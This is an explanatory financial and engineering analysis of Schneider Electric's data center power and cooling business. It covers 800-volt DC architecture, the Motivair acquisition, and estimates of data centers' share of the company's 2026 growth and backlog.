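The data center sales behind Schneider's growth in North America and Asia consist mostly of equipment that carries electricity from the grid to the computer chips and equipment that carries heat from the chips outdoors. Schneider Electric (2024) describes its range as "grid-to-chip and chip-to-chiller" and aims it at AI racks (the steel cabinets that hold the computers) that draw more than 100 kilowatts (kW).

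### From the grid to the rack

Power is voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and thinner wires. Large data centers therefore take electricity from the grid at medium voltage, or thousands of volts. It arrives as three-phase alternating current (AC), carried by three conductors. Delivering 1 megawatt (MW, or 1,000 kW) takes about 42 amperes in each conductor at 13,800 volts, compared with about 1,390 amperes at 415 volts, a common voltage inside the building.

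| Equipment, in order from the grid | What it does |
|---|---|
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Receives the supply, divides it among circuits and disconnects any circuit that has a fault |
| Transformer | Lowers the voltage to 415 or 480 volts |
| Low-voltage switchgear | Divides the power among computer halls and protects each circuit |
| Three-phase UPS | Carries the load on batteries when the grid fails |
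| Busways and distribution units | Carry the power along the rows of racks and divide it among them |
| Rack | Holds the computers, along with power supplies that convert AC to direct current (DC) at about 54 volts |

Schneider sells equipment for each of these steps. Its medium-voltage range includes RM AirSeT switchgear, which doesn't use sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆), an insulating gas that is also a very strong greenhouse gas. A new version works at up to 38,000 volts, according to Chakraborty's *Schneider Electric unveils power solutions for AI data centers* (2026). Transformers get less attention in the company's announcements, but Reuters' *Schneider Electric third-quarter revenue tops estimates* listed them among its products when quarterly revenue was €6.64 billion.

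The UPS is the most specialized part of the chain. In the usual design for large sites, it converts incoming AC to DC, uses some of the DC to keep batteries charged, and converts the rest back to AC for the computers. The batteries usually need to last only a few minutes, until generators start. Schneider's largest recent model, the Galaxy VXL, handles up to 1.25 MW in one frame, as Chakraborty reported. Operators usually install more UPS capacity than the computers need, so a unit can fail or be serviced without interrupting power.

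Schneider's part of the chain largely ends at the rack. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, lists Schneider under "data center power systems" among its partners for new power systems. It lists companies such as Delta and LiteOn as suppliers of power components, while semiconductor makers such as Infineon and Texas Instruments supply the chips that convert power close to the processor. Changes in rack design can move work, and therefore sales, from one group of suppliers to another.

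### Why AI racks draw so much power

Racks drew tens of kilowatts for most of the industry's history, according to Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026), a blog article that compiles figures from suppliers and analysts. AI racks draw far more because designers pack their chips closely together. The chips work on the same task and exchange data constantly, and short connections are faster and use less energy. NVIDIA's current racks hold 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

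Operators already deploy 150 kW racks, according to w.media's *800V DC demands a system rethink*. NVIDIA's power roadmap starts at 145 kW, rises to 330 kW and then 570 kW, and reaches 1 MW in later designs, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*. A 1 MW rack would use about as much electricity as 800 average American homes.

Sources differ on where Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's new generation, falls on that scale. StorageReview associates it with the 330 kW step, while Nexithon Technologies says the published rack specification supports at most 250 kW. Both figures are several times what an ordinary rack draws.

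AI increases the need for backup power and switchgear mainly because companies are building so many more megawatts of data centers. Higher rack power does not by itself increase the amount a site needs. A data center with 100 MW of computers needs 100 MW of UPS capacity whether it uses 10,000 racks of 10 kW or about 690 racks of 145 kW. Higher rack power does change what companies buy close to the rack. It makes liquid cooling necessary and, beyond a certain point, makes the 54-volt supply inside the rack impractical.

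The load from AI computers also changes unusually fast. *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) explains that large groups of GPUs can raise or lower their power consumption together. The supply must therefore handle sudden swings as well as a high average load. Energy storage in or near the rack can absorb some of these swings. Vera Rubin racks have 20 times more energy storage than the previous design, according to StorageReview.

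### Getting the heat out

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site with 100 MW of computers has to remove close to 100 MW of heat. In an air-cooled hall, large cooling units blow cold air toward the front of the racks. Fans in the computers pull it across the chips, and the warm air returns to the cooling units.

Air cooling is limited by how little heat air can hold. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, a 10 kW rack needs about 0.55 cubic meters of air per second, and a 145 kW rack needs 8. To get that much air through the front of a rack 0.6 meters wide and 2 meters high, fans would have to move it at about 24 kilometers per hour, and fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow. Water warming by the same 15°C could cool the 145 kW rack with a flow of only 2.3 liters per second.

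In the announcement of its liquid cooling range, Schneider Electric (2025) says that direct liquid cooling is up to 3,000 times more effective than air. A liter of water can carry about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same rise in temperature, which is close to Schneider's figure. The figure does not mean that a liquid-cooled site spends 3,000 times less on cooling. Schneider, which sells cooling equipment, also says in the announcement that cooling can take up to 40% of a data center's power budget.

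The rack power at which air cooling stops working depends on the air temperature, the design of the computers, and how much fan noise and power use the operator accepts. Schneider's product range shows roughly how much power each cooling method can handle. A rear-door heat exchanger is a water-cooled radiator that replaces the rack's back door. Air still cools the computers, but the door removes the heat before it enters the room. This works for racks of up to 75 kW, only about half the power of a 145 kW rack.

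For hotter racks, liquid has to reach the chip itself. The heat then travels through several pieces of equipment:

1. A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on top of the chip. Coolant flows through the channels and picks up the heat.
2. Pipes carry the warm coolant to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. The heat passes into a separate water circuit that serves the building, and the coolant returns to the chips.
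3. The building's water carries the heat to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, which releases it outdoors and sends cool water back.

The CDU keeps the two circuits apart because dirt can block the narrow channels in a cold plate. It also controls the coolant's temperature and pressure. Schneider Electric sells CDUs from 105 kW to 2.5 MW, so the largest could serve about 17 racks of 145 kW. In December 2025 it added two models for utility corridors, the service passages beside a computer hall. Putting CDUs there leaves more of the hall's floor for computers.

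For buildings where no water circuit reaches the racks, Schneider sells a heat dissipation unit, which cools the chips with liquid but releases the heat into the room's air. It handles 100 kW in a cabinet 600 millimeters wide. The room's ordinary air conditioning has to remove that heat, so the unit works for a few AI racks in an older building but is a poor fit for a whole hall of them.

The chiller has the least certain future of any part of the chain. Vera Rubin racks use coolant at 45°C, according to StorageReview. Outdoor air is cooler than that nearly all year in most places, so a radiator with fans can often cool the liquid without refrigeration. Sites with these racks may need fewer chillers or run them less. But data centers also contain storage, network equipment and older computers that need cooler air or water, and builders may want chillers in reserve for hot days.

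### The purchase of Motivair

Schneider already sold chillers and air-cooling equipment, but Motivair of Buffalo, New York, gave it a much stronger position in cooling at the chip. Schneider Electric (2024) announced the deal in October 2024, saying that air cooling alone could not handle the extra heat from AI computing. Motivair, founded in 1988, had just over 150 employees and made cold plates, CDUs, rear doors and chillers. It was known for cooling supercomputers, which needed more than air cooling years before commercial data centers did. Its CDUs now cool six of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to Schneider Electric.

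Schneider agreed to pay $850 million in cash for 75% of Motivair and expected to buy the other 25% in 2028. That price values the whole company at about $1.13 billion, including the value of a tax benefit. Schneider called this a "mid-single digit multiple" of the revenue it projected for Motivair in 2025. If the multiple was between four and six, the projected revenue was roughly $190 million to $280 million, or less than 1% of Schneider's own.

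Motivair was therefore far too small to change the group's sales by itself when it joined. Schneider gained products that it could sell through a much larger organization, to customers who already bought its power equipment. Motivair also works with NVIDIA and other chip designers while their products are still in development. This is valuable because a cold plate has to fit a particular chip, and a CDU needs approval for use with a particular rack. Schneider has since expanded Motivair's production from Buffalo to Italy and India.

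In 2024, Schneider cited forecasts from the research firm Omdia and several banks that the liquid cooling market would grow by more than 30% a year. These forecasts cover the whole market and give little indication of how much of it Schneider will win.

### Why builders pay for prefabricated modules

Schneider also assembles much of this equipment into modules before it leaves the factory. A power module can contain switchgear, a UPS, batteries and its own cooling in one steel enclosure or on a frame. The builder puts it in place and connects the cables. A cooling module can combine pumps, pipes and heat exchangers.

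The main attraction of factory-built modules is that they save time, because the electrical work can proceed while the building goes up. In conventional construction, electricians cannot start on an electrical room until the room exists. Suppose, for illustration, that the site and building take nine months and the electrical work another six, or 15 in total. If a factory builds the modules during the first nine months, and connecting and testing them takes two more, the site opens after 11 months. Factory assembly also requires fewer electricians at the site and lets workers find wiring faults before delivery, when the faults are easier to fix.

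Saving four months can be worth far more than the extra price of the modules. An AI data center's computers lose value quickly because a new generation of chips arrives every year or two, and they bring in no revenue until they have power. A company that rents out computing may also have promised a customer a starting date.

Prefabrication also has drawbacks. Modules have to fit on a truck, and the buyer must settle the design early, which is risky when rack power may more than double from one generation to the next, as in NVIDIA's step from 145 kW to 330 kW. A power module that feeds a whole hall is fairly safe because it only has to supply the hall's total power, but a module built around a particular kind of rack could be out of date before it arrives.

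The largest publicized example is an agreement with Switch, an American data center operator. In November 2025, Switch announced that it would buy $1.9 billion of prefabricated power modules, chillers and related services from Schneider in two phases (Switch, 2025). Switch called the cooling part the largest data center cooling project in North America. The project was also the first on the continent to use Schneider's Uniflair chillers.

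Even with modules, technicians still have to install the equipment on site and then "commission" it, which means testing that everything works together before the computers start. Schneider Electric said installation and commissioning led the growth of Energy Management's field services in the second quarter of 2026, and linked this to data centers.

### How much equipment one megawatt takes

As a rough estimate, a data center with 100 MW of liquid-cooled computers would need at least 80 of Schneider's largest UPS frames (1.25 MW each) and 40 of its largest CDUs (2.5 MW each), before any spares. One spare for every four UPS frames would bring the number of frames to 100. With the switchgear and transformers that feed this equipment, the busways, the racks and the chillers, the order would cover most of what the building contains apart from the computers.

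The cost per megawatt is harder to estimate because it depends on how many spares the operator wants, how hot the climate is, which voltage the site uses and how much of the work happens in a factory. Schneider does not report sales per megawatt in its quarterly tables, so outsiders cannot tell whether its data center revenue grows because customers build more megawatts or because each megawatt contains more of its equipment. Liquid cooling should raise spending on equipment per megawatt, since it adds cold plates and CDUs. A change in voltage could lower that spending, and with it the suppliers' combined revenue. Enverus Intelligence Research, an energy research firm, estimates that distributing power at 800 volts DC instead of 415 volts AC would cut a site's spending on electrical equipment by 13%, according to Nexithon Technologies.

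### Why 54 volts is too low for a 1 MW rack

Current in amperes is power in watts divided by voltage. A 1 MW rack therefore draws about 18,500 amperes (1,000,000 ÷ 54) on a 54-volt supply and 1,250 amperes at 800 volts. The table shows the same calculation for the steps in NVIDIA's roadmap.

| Rack power | Current at 54 volts DC | Current at 800 volts DC |
|---|---|---|
| 145 kW | 2,690 amperes | 180 amperes |
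| 330 kW | 6,110 amperes | 410 amperes |
| 570 kW | 10,560 amperes | 710 amperes |
| 1 MW | 18,520 amperes | 1,250 amperes |

Current heats the metal that carries it, and the heat rises with the square of the current. For the same power, the current at 54 volts is almost 15 times the current at 800 volts, so it would waste about 220 times as much power in the same copper. Designers avoid this by using much thicker copper. A 1 MW rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars, according to NVIDIA, and a site with 1,000 such racks would need up to 200 metric tons.

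The 54-volt power supplies also take up too much space. They sit on shelves in the rack, and today's racks have up to eight of these shelves. NVIDIA calculates that in a 1 MW rack, the shelves would fill up to 64 rack units, or about 2.8 meters. That is taller than a normal rack, so there would be no room left for computers.

These problems build up gradually, which may be why estimates of the limit differ. NVIDIA says that 54-volt power begins to reach physical limits above 200 kW per rack. Schneider's White Paper 213 puts the tipping point for new power designs at about 400 kW, as w.media reported, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects trouble at around 600 kW. Engineers have stretched the older method for Vera Rubin, whose specification includes a liquid-cooled copper bar rated for 5,000 amperes. At 54 volts, the bar would carry 270 kW, just above the 250 kW that Nexithon gives as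 the rack's maximum.

The change to 800 volts can also extend beyond the rack to the busways, which now carry 415 volts AC. The saving there is smaller. To deliver 1 MW, a three-phase busway needs three conductors carrying about 1,390 amperes each, while a DC busway needs two carrying 1,250 each, so DC needs about 40% less copper for the same heating. NVIDIA claims 45%, partly because DC also avoids some losses that occur only with AC. It also claims that the same conductor can carry 85% more power, which is the same saving expressed differently.

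Estimates of the energy saving vary more widely. Power passes through several conversions on its way to the chip, and each loses a little. Nexithon Technologies reports that Enverus modeled an increase from 79.8% to 93.8% in the share of grid power that reaches the processors. NVIDIA, which has reason to promote the change, claims a gain of up to 5%. Nexithon also says that each conventional stage passes on 97% to 99% of the power. At that rate, five stages would deliver 86% to 95%. Enverus's starting figure of 79.8% is below that range, so it must have assumed more stages or less efficient ones. NVIDIA's figure is the safer estimate for a modern site.

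### Schneider's work with NVIDIA

In October 2025, Schneider Electric (2025) announced that it was developing an 800-volt "sidecar" with NVIDIA for racks of up to 1.2 MW. A sidecar is a cabinet that stands next to a computer rack, converts AC from the building to 800 volts DC and passes it to the rack. Moving the bulky power supplies out of the rack leaves more room for chips. Schneider's version also contains energy storage to cover short interruptions and smooth out swings in the load.

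The two companies have also worked on whole sites. By July 2026, Schneider had designed an 800-volt data center architecture for upcoming NVIDIA chips, according to Facilities Dive (2026). It uses solid-state transformers, which change voltage with semiconductor switches instead of relying mainly on copper windings and an iron core. They can convert medium-voltage AC directly to DC.

The partnership does not give Schneider exclusive rights to this market. NVIDIA developed the architecture with Google and Microsoft through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, and more than 80 companies are building products to the specifications, according to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. Common specifications enlarge the market, but they also make any one supplier easier to replace, because customers can more easily combine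 one company's sidecar with another's busway.

Schneider's long experience with circuit breakers may be a greater advantage. Alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps a breaker extinguish the electric arc that forms when its contacts separate. Direct current doesn't, so it is harder to interrupt safely. An arc can also burn a worker or start a fire. In August 2026 Schneider published a study of such hazards in 800-volt systems, and tEDmag noted that no industry-wide standard yet covered them. Operators may hesitate to install the systems widely until there is a standard.

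### Which products could 800 volts displace?

The answer depends on how far upstream the conversion to DC moves. NVIDIA's plan has three designs, which StorageReview describes with the following dates.

| Design | Planned date | Where AC becomes 800 volts DC | Effect on existing AC equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack, or sidecar | 2026 | Next to the computer rack | The building's equipment stays as it is |
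| Row power center | 2027 | Once for a row of racks | DC busways replace AC busways along those rows |
| DC power block with solid-state transformers | 2029 | Once for a whole hall, directly from medium voltage | Conventional transformers, low-voltage switchgear and later distribution stages are no longer necessary for those racks |

The power rack, or sidecar, is good for Schneider's sales because the customer still needs the transformer, switchgear and UPS behind it. A DC power block threatens those sales. McKinsey lists low-voltage switchgear rooms, UPS units, floor distribution units and AC busways among the products that could see less demand or need a new design. Most of these are established Schneider products. Citi's *The Next Power Shift*, a podcast from the bank's analysts, predicts "permanent displacement" for makers of low-voltage transformers and UPS units as solid-state transformers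 replace their products, starting in about 2029.

Schneider can keep a data center as a customer even if it no longer sells it a particular product, because the site will still need batteries, protection and a way to divide power among racks. McKinsey expects growth in DC busways, DC backup systems and DC-rated breakers. Uptime Intelligence, a data center research group, thinks Schneider is likely to offer a centralized 800-volt DC UPS by around 2028. Such a unit could replace both the AC UPS and the sidecars in a large installation. The risk for Schneider is that a combined system contains less equipment per megawatt, or that power electronics specialists win part of the work.

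AC equipment will also stay in most buildings for some time. Storage, network switches and cooling equipment can stay on AC while only the densest racks use DC, and existing sites have little reason to replace working transformers. Medium-voltage switchgear looks like the power product least likely to be displaced, since even a DC power block needs a protected connection to the grid.

The timetable may slip. NVIDIA tied full-scale production of 800-volt data centers to Kyber, a rack planned for 2027 that will hold its later Rubin Ultra chips. SemiAnalysis expects Kyber only in 2028 because of problems with a large circuit board inside the rack (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). NVIDIA denied this and said its plans had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). For the current Vera Rubin generation,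 the 800-volt power rack is only an option, according to TrendForce (TechNews, 2026, *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用*). A delay to Kyber would postpone many of Schneider's sidecar sales, but its UPS units and low-voltage switchgear would face no serious competition from DC for another year or so.

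## How much of the growth came from data centers?

Data centers probably supplied about 60% of Schneider's organic growth in the third quarter of 2026, or about 10 of the 16.9 percentage points. This is an estimate, because the company does not publish quarterly data center sales in euros. The true share could plausibly range from just under half to about 70%.

In July, Schneider Electric reported "strong double-digit" growth in second-quarter Data Center and Networks sales. Pure data centers drove the increase, while Distributed IT grew by a low-single-digit percentage. Schneider Electric (2026) had also used "strong double-digit" to describe growth in pure data center sales in the fourth quarter of 2025.

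The phrase covers a wide range of growth rates. It seems to start at around 20%, because Schneider also used it for US sales of Energy Management in two quarters when the division grew 19.4% and 24.8% in North America as a whole. It must stop short of 100%, where "triple-digit" begins, so data center sales could have grown 25% or 60%.

### Is the 30% share a share of orders or of revenue?

Data Center and Networks made up 30% of Schneider's orders in 2025, the trade publication Utility Dive reported after the full-year results, which matches Parodi's report. The closest figure for revenue is a forecast from October 2025, when Hilary Maxson expected data centers to provide more than 24% of revenue in the coming year, according to BNN Bloomberg.

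When data center orders grow faster than deliveries, data centers make up a smaller share of revenue than of orders. The backlog gives a rough idea of the gap. Schneider had revenue of €40.2 billion in 2025 and its backlog rose by €3.9 billion, so it must have received about €44.1 billion of new orders. Data centers' 30% share of those orders is €13.2 billion. If data centers accounted for the entire €3.7 billion rise in Energy Management's backlog, Schneider delivered about €9.5 billion to them, or 24% of revenue. If they accounted for only 30% of the total rise in the backlog, they provided 30% of revenue.

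The lower figure is probably more accurate. Data center orders at least doubled in the fourth quarter of 2025, too late for most of them to become revenue that year. Schneider Electric also said that its backlog had grown most in Systems in North America because of data centers. The share could even have been two or three points below 24%, because the weaker dollar reduced the backlog's value in euros, which hid some of the new orders.

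### A first estimate

On a comparable basis, Schneider's third-quarter revenue rose by €1,661 million, from €9,799 million in 2025. If data centers were 30% of the 2025 figure, or about €2,940 million, and sales to all other customers grew 8%, about the same as Industrial Automation, those other customers would have added about €550 million. Data centers would have added the remaining €1,110 million, or two-thirds of the total increase, and their sales would have grown 38%.

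The table varies both assumptions.

| Growth outside data centers | Data center growth, if 24% of revenue a year earlier | Data centers' share of total growth | Data center growth, if 30% of revenue a year earlier | Data centers' share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 52% | 73% | 43% | 75% |
| 8% | 45% | 64% | 38% | 67% |
| 10% | 39% | 55% | 33% | 59% |
| 12% | 33% | 46% | 29% | 50% |

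Data centers' share of the growth depends much more on how fast the rest of the company grew than on whether data centers started at 24% or 30% of revenue. Each additional two percentage points of growth in the rest of the company lowers the data center share by eight or nine points, while the choice of starting figure changes it by two to four.

These rates apply to the whole end-market, including Distributed IT. If Distributed IT was a fifth of the end-market and grew 2%, an overall rate of 38% would mean that pure data center sales grew about 47%.

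The regional results do not show how fast the rest of the company grew. In the second quarter, Energy Management's sales outside data centers grew by more than 7.8% in Europe, but its sales to Industry and Infrastructure fell in the United States. Growth of 8% is a reasonable starting estimate, but the kinds of equipment Schneider sold suggest that it is slightly too low.

### What the split between Products and Systems suggests

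In the third quarter, Products were 48% of revenue and grew 17% organically, according to Quartr's *Schneider Electric (SU) investor relations material*. Systems were 35% and grew 22%, and Software and Services were 17% and grew 7%. Applying these percentages to total revenue gives a rough estimate of the euros each category added.

| Category | Organic growth, second quarter | Added (€ million) | Organic growth, third quarter | Added (€ million) |
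|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 13% | 620 | 17% | 800 |
| Systems | 28% | 880 | 22% | 720 |
| Software and Services | 6% | 120 | 7% | 130 |
| Total | 16.5% | 1,620 | 16.9% | 1,650 |

The published percentages are rounded, so each amount could be off by about €30 million, but the total for the third quarter is close to the actual €1,661 million.

Products added more revenue than Systems in the third quarter, which is surprising if data centers supplied two-thirds of the growth, because most large data center orders are for Systems. Systems provided only 44% of the increase. Even if data centers had accounted for all the growth in Systems, they would also have needed to add almost €390 million in Products and services to reach two-thirds of the total.

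Data centers buy Products, including the electrical panels and racks that Schneider Electric listed among their orders in late 2025. Schneider also sells many breakers through distributors and may not always know which ones end up in a data center. But other customers bought more too. In the second quarter, sales of electrical distribution products and Systems both grew strongly in all four end-markets, with data centers leading the growth in Systems.

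The next table shows three possible combinations. The percentages are guesses, chosen to fit the company's descriptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers' share of growth in Systems | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Data centers' share of growth in Products | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Data centers' share of growth in Software and Services | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Sales added by data centers (€ million) | 770 | 1,000 | 1,160 |
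| Data centers' share of total growth | 47% | 60% | 70% |

Data centers could therefore have provided two-thirds of the growth, but that is toward the high end. If they provided 85% of the growth in Systems, they would also have had to provide more than half of the growth in Products to reach two-thirds overall.

In the middle case, data center sales grew 34% to 43%, depending on their starting level, and reached 29% to 34% of revenue. Sales to everyone else grew about 9%, as fast as the whole group grew in 2025, so Schneider would have had a good quarter even without the boom.

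### Why Products sped up while Systems slowed

Year-on-year growth in Systems slowed from 28% in the second quarter of 2026 to 22% in the third because sales in 2025 had risen between the same two quarters. Sales were about €4.0 billion in both quarters of 2026, compared with about €3.13 billion and €3.29 billion a year earlier on a comparable basis.

The slowdown does not point to weaker demand, since data center orders at least doubled again in the third quarter. Deliveries of large projects are also uneven. Systems grew 16% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Schneider Electric (2026), before its growth jumped to 28%. But if sales stayed at €4.0 billion a quarter, year-over-year growth would keep falling because the year-earlier sales would be higher. The company expects Systems to lead its growth again in the fourth quarter, according to Quartr.

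Products had an easier comparison than Systems because, on the same basis, sales of Products had slipped from about €4.77 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to €4.70 billion in the third, while sales of Systems rose. But sales of Products also rose by roughly €100 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the easier comparison explains less than half of the acceleration in their growth from 13% to 17%.

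The slight increase in the group's growth rate, from 16.5% to 16.9%, therefore came from Products, while Systems held it back. This probably made the group's growth a little less dependent on data centers. In the middle case, data centers supplied about 65% of the growth in the second quarter and 60% in the third. This conclusion would be wrong if data centers had suddenly begun buying a much larger share of Products.

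### How much of the growth was price?

Higher prices explain part of the growth in Products. Nathan Fast, who succeeded Maxson as chief financial officer in April 2026, told analysts in July that price had contributed about 4 points of the 13% growth in the second quarter. It had contributed about 2 points in each of the previous two quarters, according to a transcript published by Stock Alarm.

That leaves about 9 points of growth from volume, the quantity of equipment sold. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Products had grown 4%, about half from price and half from volume. Growth thus rose by 9 points in two quarters, and only about 2 of those points came from price.

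In late 2025, Schneider was raising prices mainly in North America, in response to tariffs, while falling prices in China offset part of the gain. It raised prices at the start of 2026 and again in the second quarter. The increases from the start of the year took several months to show up fully in sales. Blum is counting on further price increases, according to trend's *Schneider Electric hebt dank Rechenzentrenboom Ausblick an* (2026).

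If price contributed between 4 and 6 points to the growth of Products in the third quarter, it added €190 million to €280 million. That would be 2 to 3 points of the group's 16.9% growth, leaving about 14 or 15 points for volume. The calculation may understate the effect of price because it counts any price increases in Systems as volume. Schneider negotiates those prices project by project and does not publish how much they have risen.

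Price increases probably contributed more to growth outside data centers, where Products make up a larger share of what customers buy. If those customers bought three-quarters of all Products, price increases would account for between a fifth and a third of their roughly €660 million of growth, and the volume they bought would have grown 6% or 7% instead of 9%.

### Chip factories, power grids and buildings

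Semiconductor factories were the fastest-growing group of customers outside data centers. Their orders at least doubled in the second quarter of 2026, with China & East Asia and North America in the lead. These factories also led sales growth in the Industry end-market.

Much of this growth depends indirectly on data centers, because AI requires many processors and memory chips. When an analyst asked on the July call whether Schneider's growth in China was all due to AI, Blum replied that a large part of the semiconductor business was related to data centers, "but not only", according to Stock Alarm. The 60% estimate leaves out chip factories, so AI's total contribution was larger. Every €100 million of growth from factories that make AI chips would add 6 percentage points to the estimate.

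Demand from power grids depends less on AI. Utilities are connecting solar and wind farms, replacing old equipment and preparing for more electric heating and transport. Grids and transport projects drove strong growth in sales to the Infrastructure end-market in the second quarter. Some of the demand was for switchgear without SF₆.

Blum argued that almost all electricity consumption comes from outside data centers, which use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity and will use a little over 3% even after the boom. That is true of total consumption, but utilities build new capacity mainly to meet growth. If total consumption rose 20% while data centers' share of it rose from 1.5% to 3%, data centers would account for about a tenth of the increase. Their share of the increase would be much higher in places where data centers are concentrated.

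Most of the growth in the Buildings end-market came from non-residential buildings, especially in Europe. Hospitals, public administration and real estate had the strongest demand in the second quarter. These buildings contain a lot of equipment that needs reliable power, and their owners often replace the controls to save energy. Orders across the end-market were flat in the fourth quarter of 2025 but strong in the next two quarters. Schneider expects its building business to grow only 4% to 5% a year over the next five years, according to Utility Dive, so the recent pace may not last.

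Housing was the weakest large market, although sales grew in the second quarter because India remained strong and Europe improved. Uncertainty about the economy and interest rates still discouraged buyers in the United States and China. Orders from water utilities fell slightly, though from a high level.

### The recovery in factory automation

Industrial Automation added about €140 million in the third quarter, or 8% of the group's organic increase. The division grew 8.1%, up from 3.0% in 2025.

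Discrete automation recovered first, with makers of packaging and other machines ordering more controls and drives from 2025 after a weak period. Schneider can deliver much of this equipment quickly. By the second quarter of 2026, the recovery had spread to several product types and most regions. Most of the customers Schneider named were ordinary manufacturers rather than data centers.

Process automation sales took longer to recover because a chemical plant or a mine may wait many months for a control system after ordering it. They began to grow again only in the second quarter of 2026. Energy and chemical companies led the recovery in North America, while Europe was further behind.

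AVEVA, the division's software business, also contributed. The annual value of its recurring contracts was 11% higher at the end of June than a year earlier, and its second-quarter revenue grew by a high-single-digit percentage. AVEVA has almost finished moving customers from perpetual licenses, which they pay for once, to subscriptions.

Industrial Automation's growth slowed from 11.0% in the second quarter to 8.1% in the third, at least partly because the comparison with 2025 became harder. The division had returned to growth only in the third quarter of 2025, when its sales rose about 6%. The full-year figures imply that sales had fallen by about 1% in the first half of that year.

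## How do data center orders become revenue?

Schneider's data center orders at least doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its sales to data centers probably grew only 34% to 43%. Most of the gap arises because operators order power and cooling equipment months or years before they open a site, while Schneider counts the revenue only as it builds or delivers that equipment.

### From order to commissioning

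Schneider can ship a catalogue breaker from stock. A large data center order goes through several stages first.

| Stage | What happens | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The customer commits to buy, and the order enters the backlog | None |
| Engineering | Both sides agree on drawings, ratings and layout | Little or none |
| Purchasing | Schneider buys parts and reserves time in a factory | Little or none |
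| Manufacture | Workers assemble and test the equipment | Some, if the contract qualifies for gradual revenue |
| Delivery | The equipment reaches the site | Most or all of the rest |
| Installation and commissioning | Technicians connect everything and test it as a whole | Service revenue, as they do the work |

Schneider follows the international accounting standard for revenue, IFRS 15, under which a seller records revenue when the customer gains control of the goods. For a standard product, that usually means delivery. For equipment built to one customer's design, the seller records revenue gradually if it could not easily redirect the equipment to another customer and the contract entitles it to payment for work already done.

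Suppose a power module sells for €10 million and costs €7 million to build. Once the manufacturer has spent €2.8 million, or 40% of the cost, it records €4 million of revenue, even though the module is still in the factory. Under either method, a deposit counts as a liability rather than revenue until the manufacturer does the work.

Commissioning comes last, so growth in services should follow growth in equipment. Schneider expects services growth to speed up in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Quartr.

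### How long the wait is

As a rough industry guide, catalogue products take days or weeks to deliver, while large UPS units and switchgear often take from six months to more than a year. The biggest transformers, which connect a site to the grid, can take two years or longer. Suppliers spend much of that time waiting for parts or a free production slot, and they record almost no revenue during the wait, even on contracts where they recognize revenue gradually.

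Schneider's backlog gives another estimate of how long orders take to become revenue. At the end of 2025 it equaled seven and a half months of revenue, but that average mixes long projects with products that ship almost immediately. If Systems orders made up 60% to 80% of the backlog, which is a guess, they equaled 13 to 18 months of Systems sales.

The sales figures are consistent with a lag between orders and revenue, but they are too uneven to show how long it is. Schneider Electric reported that systems sales grew 19% in the fourth quarter of 2025, when data center orders surged. Growth slipped the next quarter, then jumped in the second quarter of 2026. Customers had probably placed some of the orders behind that jump before the surge.

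### What happens when orders double

If a company receives €100 million of orders every quarter and delivers each quarter's orders in equal parts over the following eight quarters, its sales will settle at €100 million a quarter and its backlog at €450 million.

Now suppose orders double to €200 million for one quarter and then return to normal. The extra €100 million raises sales by €12.5 million, or 12.5%, in each of the next eight quarters.

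The table shows what happens if orders double in quarter 1 and stay at the new level. Growth rates compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Orders (€ million) | Order growth | Sales (€ million) | Sales growth | Backlog at end of quarter (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 100 | 0% | 550 |
| 2 | 200 | 100% | 112.5 | 12.5% | 637.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 100% | 125 | 25% | 712.5 |
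| 4 | 200 | 100% | 137.5 | 37.5% | 775 |
| 5 | 200 | 0% | 150 | 50% | 825 |
| 6 | 200 | 0% | 162.5 | 44% | 862.5 |
| 8 | 200 | 0% | 187.5 | 36% | 900 |
| 10 | 200 | 0% | 200 | 23% | 900 |
| 13 | 200 | 0% | 200 | 0% | 900 |

Sales growth peaks at 50% in quarter 5, when order growth drops to zero. Sales growth then stays above 20% for more than a year, even though quarterly orders never exceed their quarter 1 level.

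Sales can stay level for several quarters after orders fall. If orders dropped back to €100 million in quarter 5, sales would stay at €150 million through quarter 9 and start to decline in quarter 10. The backlog would shrink from €775 million to €725 million in quarter 5, so it would give more than a year's warning of the decline in sales.

Schneider's deliveries are much less regular than in this example. In Canada, Energy Management sales fell by a mid-single-digit percentage in the fourth quarter of 2025, partly because the company had delivered data center projects there a year earlier. Sales there grew by double digits again in the next quarter. But the example still shows why order growth and sales growth can move in opposite directions. From the fourth quarter of 2026, Schneider will compare its data center orders with those from a period when they had already at least doubled. Order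 growth could then fall sharply while the factories are busier than ever.

### The record backlog

The latest backlog figure in euros is €25,362 million at the end of 2025, up 18% from €21,420 million a year earlier. Energy Management had €21,340 million of it, up 21%, and Industrial Automation had €4,022 million, up 8%. Schneider Electric reported a record backlog again in July 2026 without giving an amount, and Blum spoke of "another record backlog" at the end of September, according to KSL.

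A rough calculation suggests that data centers alone increased the backlog by at least €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Data centers placed an estimated €13.2 billion of orders in 2025, with an unusually large share in the fourth quarter, so their orders in the third quarter of that year may have been around €2.6 billion. Doubling that gives at least €5.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, when deliveries to data centers were probably between €3.3 billion and €3.9 billion.

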